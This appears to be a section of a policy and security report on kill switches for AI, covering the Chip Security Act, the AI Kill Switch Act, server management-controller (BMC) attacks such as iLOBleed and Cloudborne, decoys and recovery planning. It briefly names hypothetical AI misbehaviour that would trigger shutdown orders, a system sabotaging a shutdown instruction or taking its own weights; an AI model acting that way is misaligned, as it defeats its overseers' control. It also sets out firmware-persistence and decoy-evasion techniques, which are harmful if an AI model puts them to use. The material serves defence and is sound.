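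In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that the check was only 16 bits long, so a random field had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A caller could try random fields until one worked, which took well under an hour. The receiving chip would accept the call, but the authorities would find no usable key in the field.

The flaw Blaze found in Clipper let users evade the government's access. Clipper is good evidence that a compulsory control can fail to do its job, especially when its design is partly secret, as Clipper's was. But because the flaw did not let criminals listen to other people's calls, it is weak evidence for Nvidia's larger claim that hostile actors would seize a kill switch.

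The telephone-interception systems that US law has required since 1994 are a better example. They let the authorities listen to calls with a court order. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA announced that intruders linked to the Chinese government had broken into several US telecommunications companies. Among other things, the intruders had copied some of the information subject to court-ordered requests. The case shows that attackers can get into systems built for official use. But the agencies did not claim that the intruders had started their own wiretaps, and copying information is different from shutting down a network.

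The mere suspicion that a switch exists can also do harm. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* suggests that US proposals for tracking chips had fuelled the concern. Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors, kill switches or spyware. The allegation is unproven because the regulator published no evidence. Nvidia's denial is also unproven, since the company has a large commercial interest in its customers' trust and outsiders cannot inspect everything in its chips.

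### What the Chip Security Act requires

The Chip Security Act, a US proposal to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China, prompted much of this argument. Its supporters say it requires only a check on where the chips are.

One way to check a chip's location is to time a signal's round trip to it. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip returns an answer signed with its own key. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes t seconds, the chip can be at most c × t ÷ 2 away, where c is about 300,000 kilometres a second. A round trip of one millisecond puts the chip within 150 kilometres of the server. Network delays can only make the chip look farther away than it is.

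*The Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, argues that software for checking a chip's location is neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. It defines a backdoor as hidden, undocumented access, whereas the chip's owner would know about the location software and control it. The software could not slow or stop the chip and, unlike the Clipper chip, would have no access to the owner's data.

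The distinction is sound, but the Fund overstates its case twice. It quotes Nvidia as accepting that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". In Nvidia's post, the word "optional" comes directly before that phrase, and a check that the law requires is not optional. The Fund also claims that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the text does not explicitly forbid them.

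The table compares two versions of the bill, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) and the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic requirement | Exported chips must have location verification | Exporters must have a reliable way to show whether chips have been illegally diverted |
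| Accepted methods | Not specified | Site audits, attestations by reliable companies, location checks by signal or other approved methods |
| Disabling chips | Commerce must study ways to change how illegally acquired chips function | Nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a kill switch |
| Further mechanisms | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require those it finds appropriate |

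Critics had some reason to worry about the original bill. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warned that Commerce would have to assess ways of degrading or disabling chips. A study of how to change a chip's functions could easily cover kill switches, although the Senate text does not use that term.

The June 2026 version removes that study. Its clause on kill switches specifies what the section does not direct Commerce to do, but does not forbid Commerce to do it. Commerce could still require "enhanced" mechanisms after studying any method it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. The section also does not change Commerce's other enforcement powers. Commerce would have to give priority to reducing cybersecurity risks, which would make a kill switch harder to justify, and a court might interpret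 the clause more broadly. Even so, a supporter who wants a ban should ask Congress to write one.

The June text has little practical effect on operators. It does not apply to chips inside the United States. A failed check on a chip abroad may lead to a report to the government, after reasonable time to investigate, but it doesn't stop the chip. Location software would still add an access path, because something on the operator's network has to answer messages from outside. An operator that wants to avoid this could ask to use site audits instead.

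The argument that chip tracking is not feasible has become much weaker. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, later said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. But on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud companies would have to use its tool to verify their chips' locations. The tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

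By 4 December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century, and the last committee chairman they needed had approved this the day before. The journalist Maggie Eastland reported that the act had changed very little. Congress had not yet published the final defence package or voted on it, so operators should check whether the final text still includes the clause on kill switches.

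### Laws that would order a shutdown

Other American bills concern the AI service rather than the chip. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after news of the Hugging Face attack. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The secretary of homeland security could order developers to use that ability.

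The bill would cover few companies. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, it would apply only to systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop and bring in at least $500 million a year. The government could act if, for example, a system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, gained unauthorised access to its own weights, or caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended behaviour. Orders would have to be proportionate, so officials might first tell a company to limit access or disable one capability.

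The company would carry out the order itself. Homeland Security would have no direct access to its servers, and no government office would have a universal switch. This is much safer than giving the government a switch, because an intruder who broke into the department's computers could not turn off any AI service from there.

The intruder could still send a false order. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports fines of up to $20 million a day for violating an emergency order, so a frightened duty manager might obey before checking that the order is real. A covered company would need to agree with the department in advance on how to confirm an order, perhaps by calling a number already on file. The company's own two-of-three rule should apply to official orders too.

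Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, told Reason it was very unlikely that the government could use such a law quickly against a cyber intrusion. He also worried that companies would do only the legal minimum. His concern about speed is reasonable, since an attack may be over before officials have consulted each other. But the bill would also require companies to build and maintain their own stops, which they could use without waiting for an order. Even a legal minimum would help where a company has no working stop.

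The Frontier Act, introduced the same month, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) listed both bills as pending in mid-September. Quick action was unlikely because the House was about to leave until after the November elections. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to have a stop button or similar procedure once its rules for such systems apply.

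A government may not need a new law or technical access to take an AI model out of service, because it can order the company to do so with the controls its staff already have. Lieu said that the cybersecurity abilities of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, had led the US Commerce Department to temporarily limit their availability, according to Arab48's *مشروع قانون أميركي يقترح "زر قتل" للذكاء الاصطناعي في حالات الطوارئ* (2026). He was promoting his own bill at the time, and the brief account does not give the terms of the restrictions.

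A government order that bars foreigners from using a model can cut off everyone, because a developer that cannot tell which users are foreign may have to turn the model off entirely. An operator that rents the model would then lose its service even if its own servers, passwords and emergency stops were all working. The operator can prepare by keeping a second model ready, preferably from a developer in a different jurisdiction, and by checking that its application works with that model.

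## Testing the defences, detecting misuse and restoring service

Five figures, updated every quarter, give an operator most of the information it needs to judge whether the work of closing, guarding or limiting its access paths is done. The targets below are suggestions.

| Measure | Reasonable target |
|---|---|
| Known access paths that have a named owner | All |
| Time from discovering an unneeded path to taking it out of use | 14 days |
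| Paths that reach more than half the service | None, apart from any the operator has decided to keep |
| Unlisted paths that an outside team finds | None |
| Last full restoration, from bare servers to answering users | Within the past year |

### How a good figure can hide a risk

The share of paths with an owner counts only the paths the operator has found. In the earlier example of two overlapping lists, the operator had found 46 paths and estimated that about 50 existed. Once all 46 have owners, the figure is 100%, although about four paths still have none. Some people are also listed as owners but don't actually look after their paths. A better check is to pick ten paths at random, call their owners, and count only those who can explain what the path is for.

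Time to removal is measured from discovery, so an account that lay forgotten for six years counts as two days if the operator disabled it two days after finding it. If 95 of 100 paths close within two days and the other five stay open for a year, the median is still no more than two days, so the operator should also report the age of the oldest open path.

The hypothetical 1,000-server service starts with three access paths that each reach more than half of its servers. Splitting each path by site leaves none with that reach. However, if the two halves of a path still share a laptop, a password or an identity provider, the operator should count them as one path.

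A clean result from an outside team depends on how well the team searched. Suppose the operator believes there is a 60% chance that one path is missing from its list, and that the team would find such a path half the time. If the team finds nothing, the chance falls only to

(0.6 × 0.5) ÷ (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4) ≈ 43%.

The operator can estimate the team's success rate by planting ten harmless test paths beforehand and counting how many the team reports. The operator then has to remove all ten.

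Moore's survey of factory passwords contains a clean result of this kind. He found such passwords on 669 of 7,816 servers with the fourth generation of HPE's BMC, on one of 4,185 with the fifth, and on none of 2,342 with the sixth. The drop may reflect the limits of his search rather than more careful owners, because he had completed it only for all-digit passwords. He warns that a zero for the newer generations means nobody has looked properly.

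The date of the last restoration drill can also mislead. The team may have restored ten servers on a quiet afternoon, with the password store and the network working normally, and never touched the firmware. A drill should count only if the team began without the password store or the network, and the record should include how long each server took to restore.

### Misuse that looks like maintenance

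An intruder with a working BMC password sends the same commands as a technician, and those commands run below the level that security software on the server can inspect. Defenders therefore have no failed logins or malicious program to detect. NVIDIA warns that BMCs often run outside a company's normal security monitoring.

Watching the management network helps, but it misses commands that software on a server sends to its own BMC, because these travel over connections inside the machine.

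Several records can reveal misuse, and each has a blind spot.

| Record | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The BMC's own audit log | Logins, new accounts, power commands, firmware updates | Anything that malicious firmware leaves out |
| The jump host's session log | Who sent which command | Intruders who found a way around the jump host |
| Traffic records from the management switches | Connections to a BMC from any other address | Commands from inside the server |
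| Power readings from the rack | When a server stopped drawing power | Who stopped it |
| Work orders | Whether anyone had planned the work | Repairs that nobody wrote down |

Comparing these records is more useful than studying any one of them. If the power readings show that a server stopped drawing power at 3:10 a.m. and its BMC log has no entry for that time, either the power failed or someone tampered with the log.

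*The iLOBleed Implant*, by Eclypsium, which sells firmware security products, recommends monitoring the audit logs of HPE's BMCs through Redfish. The operator should copy the entries to another machine as they appear, because an intruder may not need full privileges to erase them from the board. In Moore's comparison of BMC products, accounts one level below administrator can clear the event log.

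The copies also need protection. IBM's *This Power System update is being released to address CVE-2026-8058* describes a flaw that could cause a BMC to write a user's password to its audit log, where any administrator could read it.

Alarms also have to be rare enough for people to act on them. Suppose technicians log in to BMCs 40 times a day and forget the work order 2% of the time. If every login set off an alarm, staff would get 40 alarms a day and soon ignore them. Limiting the alarm to logins without a work order would reduce false alarms to less than one a day on average.

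### Decoys

A decoy is an account, device or credential that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any use of it is suspicious, even with a valid password. It could be a spare BMC on the management network, a password in the password store for a server that doesn't exist, or a key to an empty folder in the model store.

If one site of the hypothetical service adds five decoys to its 500 real BMCs, an intruder who connects to 50 of these addresses at random has about a 41% chance of reaching at least one decoy. With 20 decoys, the chance is about 87%. An intruder who already knows which server to attack will reach none, so decoys work best against someone exploring the network or trying to shut down all of it.

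Intruders can also learn to recognise decoys. Moore's scanning program checked for nine signs of a decoy, such as a certificate containing the word "honeypot", BMCs from two makers at one address, or twelve or more open ports. It skipped every device it flagged. The most convincing decoy is a real BMC on a spare server, listed in the inventory like the other BMCs.

Adding a decoy account to a server that is doing real work is risky, and using a spare machine is safer. Even an account with the lowest privilege level may be able to open the server's text console, because the firmware assigns that function to the lowest level in 19 of the 22 product entries Moore compared.

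The operator's own internal scans will set off the decoys, so they regularly test the alarm, which is broken if a scan doesn't trigger it.

### iLOBleed and the limits of reinstalling

In December 2021 Amnpardaz, a security firm in Tehran, reported that attackers had hidden malware in the BMCs of Iranian organisations' HPE servers. HPE calls its BMC iLO, and Amnpardaz named the implant iLOBleed. According to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers*, the firm had been investigating such incidents since 2020. The attackers had disguised the implant as a BMC firmware module and set it to wipe the server's disks at intervals.

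Reinstalling the operating system changes only the data on the server's disks. The BMC's firmware, settings and accounts are stored on a separate memory chip, so they remain even if the disks are replaced. A victim who restored an infected server from backup could therefore lose the data again later.

A firmware update should have removed the implant, but the implant blocked updates and displayed the new version number anyway. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that the false upgrade came "with all the right messages and logs". The researchers noticed that an infected BMC displayed version 2.55 on the login page from version 2.30, which HPE had since redesigned. This is an unreliable way to detect an implant, since the attackers could have copied the new page.

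Nearly everything known about the attacks comes from Amnpardaz, which did not identify the attackers or establish how they got in. HPE told The Hacker News (2021) that the attackers had exploited a flaw it disclosed and patched in 2017. If so, a fix had been available for about three years by the first known incidents.

HPE (2022) lists the next generation, iLO 5, as unaffected by that flaw. Eclypsium warned, however, that attackers might still infect an iLO 5 system if they could first install an older, vulnerable version of its firmware, and advised owners to disable downgrades.

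Amnpardaz has since released a free tool, described in its *What is iLO?*, that copies the firmware from an HPE BMC and compares it with known good versions. This is much better than trusting a version number. If a board is seriously suspect, a technician should read the memory chip directly, because malicious firmware could give the tool a false copy.

### Cloudborne and rented servers

Eclypsium had shown in 2019 that a BMC can also carry changes from one customer to the next. Its researchers tested SoftLayer, IBM's service for renting out whole servers, as Eclypsium describes in its account of the experiment, which it called Cloudborne:

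1. They rented a server and wrote down its serial numbers.
2. They changed one bit in the BMC's firmware, inside a comment that had no effect, and installed the altered version. They also added an administrator account to the BMC.
3. They returned the server to IBM.
4. They rented more servers from a different customer account until they got the same machine back.

IBM had removed the extra administrator account but not the altered firmware. The BMC's main password was unchanged, and its logs still held traces of earlier use. Someone who checked only the account list would have concluded that IBM's cleaning had worked.

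IBM called the problem low severity, while Eclypsium scored it 9.3 out of 10. Eclypsium's score is more convincing for a company that rents servers to run an important service, because a previous customer could have planted firmware that disables the machine on command. However, the experiment made only a harmless change, and IBM found no sign that anyone had used the method maliciously.

IBM then began reinstalling the firmware on every BMC between customers, erasing the logs and generating new passwords, according to The Register's *After IBM SoftLayer fails to scrub bare-metal box firmware* (2019). Tech Monitor reports that Eclypsium still had unauthorised access the morning after IBM announced these changes. An AI operator that rents GPU servers should ask its provider what it does to the BMC between customers. With the provider's permission, the operator can also repeat the experiment.

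Reinstalling firmware is reliable only if the BMC rejects malicious versions, and Supermicro's recent patches show how hard that is to ensure. In January 2025 Supermicro patched a flaw that let attackers get a malicious update past the BMC's checks. The security company Binarly found a way around the patch, and Ivanov (2025) describes a related flaw that also defeated the component meant to guarantee the firmware's authenticity. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* reports that Supermicro's fix for that flaw was incomplete too.

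### What NIST asks of firmware

Regenscheid's guidelines for NIST, a 2017 draft that became final in 2018, divide the problem into protection, detection and recovery. All three depend on a *root of trust*, a small component that the other checks rely on. That component must therefore be unchangeable or especially well guarded.

The guidelines are mainly for manufacturers, but a buyer can turn them into tests. The table lists the draft's main requirements and a way to check each one on a spare server.

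| Part | What the device should do | Test on a spare server |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Accept only firmware with a valid signature, and refuse unauthorised returns to versions with known weaknesses | Try to install an altered version and an old one |
| Detection | Check the firmware before running it, with a component that an attack on the firmware cannot corrupt | Change one byte on the memory chip and see whether an alarm arrives |
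| Recovery | Restore an authentic copy that an attack on the running firmware cannot damage | Corrupt the firmware and time the recovery |

The draft permits recovery with or without human involvement. Automatic recovery is faster when an attack hits many machines at once. Manual recovery gives an administrator time to save evidence that overwriting the firmware can destroy. For an AI service with hundreds of identical servers, a reasonable compromise is to set aside a few infected boards for investigators and let the rest recover automatically.

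The draft also warns against restoring the version that the attacker has just defeated, since the attacker can simply break in again.

### Restoring service, in order

After an attack on the BMCs, the operator should take the following steps in order, because a mistake in an early step can undo the later ones.

1. Isolate the management network. Staff disconnect it from the office network, the internet and the other site, and separate the BMCs from one another. They save the logs and copy the firmware from a few affected boards. Technicians then have to work at the racks, because remote control is gone. Servers whose BMCs share the ordinary network port need that cable unplugged as well.

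2. Establish trusted firmware. Using a computer that the intruder could not have reached, staff download a version without the exploited flaw and check the maker's signature. Technicians write it to each board by a method that doesn't rely on the BMC's existing firmware, then read it back and compare. They should set up the BMC afresh instead of loading a saved configuration. Moore found that on one maker's BMCs an altered configuration backup could plant code that survived a reset, without any change to the firmware. The BIOS, network cards and GPUs have firmware that needs checking too.

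3. Replace credentials. This comes after the firmware because an infected BMC could capture the new passwords as staff typed them. The list includes the BMCs, the jump host, the identity provider, the schedulers, the model store and the keys to the emergency stop. IBM (2024), in a bulletin about its own BMCs, tells customers to remove unwanted administrator accounts and any open sessions they don't recognise. A new password may not be enough. Moore found a Huawei BMC with a built-in monitoring key that had full administrator rights and still worked after a password reset.

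4. Verify the model files. When the operator releases a model, a program can calculate a hash of each file, a short code that changes if the file does, and sign the list of hashes with a key that it keeps offline. Staff now recalculate the hashes and compare them with the signed list. At two gigabytes a second, a one-terabyte model takes a little over eight minutes. The same check should cover the prompts, the settings and the serving software. A match shows that nobody has changed the files since release, but it cannot reveal a backdoor that was already there.

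5. Restart in stages. Ten servers go first, on a network that no uncleaned server can reach, and then a hundred. Staff watch the first group for at least a day, because iLOBleed's repeated wiping shows that an implant may act only after a delay. They should also close the route by which the intruder entered before any server takes users' requests.

### How long restoration takes

Suppose an intruder has corrupted the BMC firmware on all 1,000 servers of the hypothetical service. Each board needs two hours of hands-on work, and the operator has 20 technicians who work eight-hour shifts:

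1,000 × 2 = 2,000 hours of work

20 × 8 = 160 hours available each day

2,000 ÷ 160 = 12.5 working days

The technicians finish 80 servers a day. If the intruder reached only one site, the technicians have 500 boards to repair and the other 500 servers keep running. In the table, each server returns to work as soon as a technician finishes it, so the time for watching the first group is not included.

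| | Both sites affected | One site affected |
|---|---|---|
| Servers working at the start | 0 | 500 |
| Working days until 400 servers work | 5 | 0 |
| Working days until 800 servers work | 10 | 3.75 |
| Working days until all 1,000 work | 12.5 | 6.25 |

If users need 800 servers, an attack on both sites causes a total shortage equivalent to five full days without service. An attack on only one site halves the number of boards to repair but reduces the shortage to about a seventh, equivalent to about 0.7 of a day.

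These results assume that all 20 technicians are free to work at the damaged site. If ten have to stay at the other site, even 500 boards take 12.5 days to repair. The results also assume that each board takes two hours. If a drill shows that it takes three, repairing all 1,000 takes 18.75 days. Replacing the boards might then be quicker, as Viasat often found with its modems, provided the operator can get hundreds of new boards at short notice.

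Three shifts a day would cut recovery from 12.5 days to just over four, but the operator would need 60 technicians. Automatic recovery could be faster still if servers can restore their own firmware. In groups of 50, at ten minutes per group, all 1,000 would take 200 minutes.

The comparison also depends on the second site being unaffected. Staff have to confirm this quickly to avoid a precautionary shutdown like Colonial Pipeline's, so drills should include reading the firmware from a sample of boards at that site and comparing it with a trusted copy.
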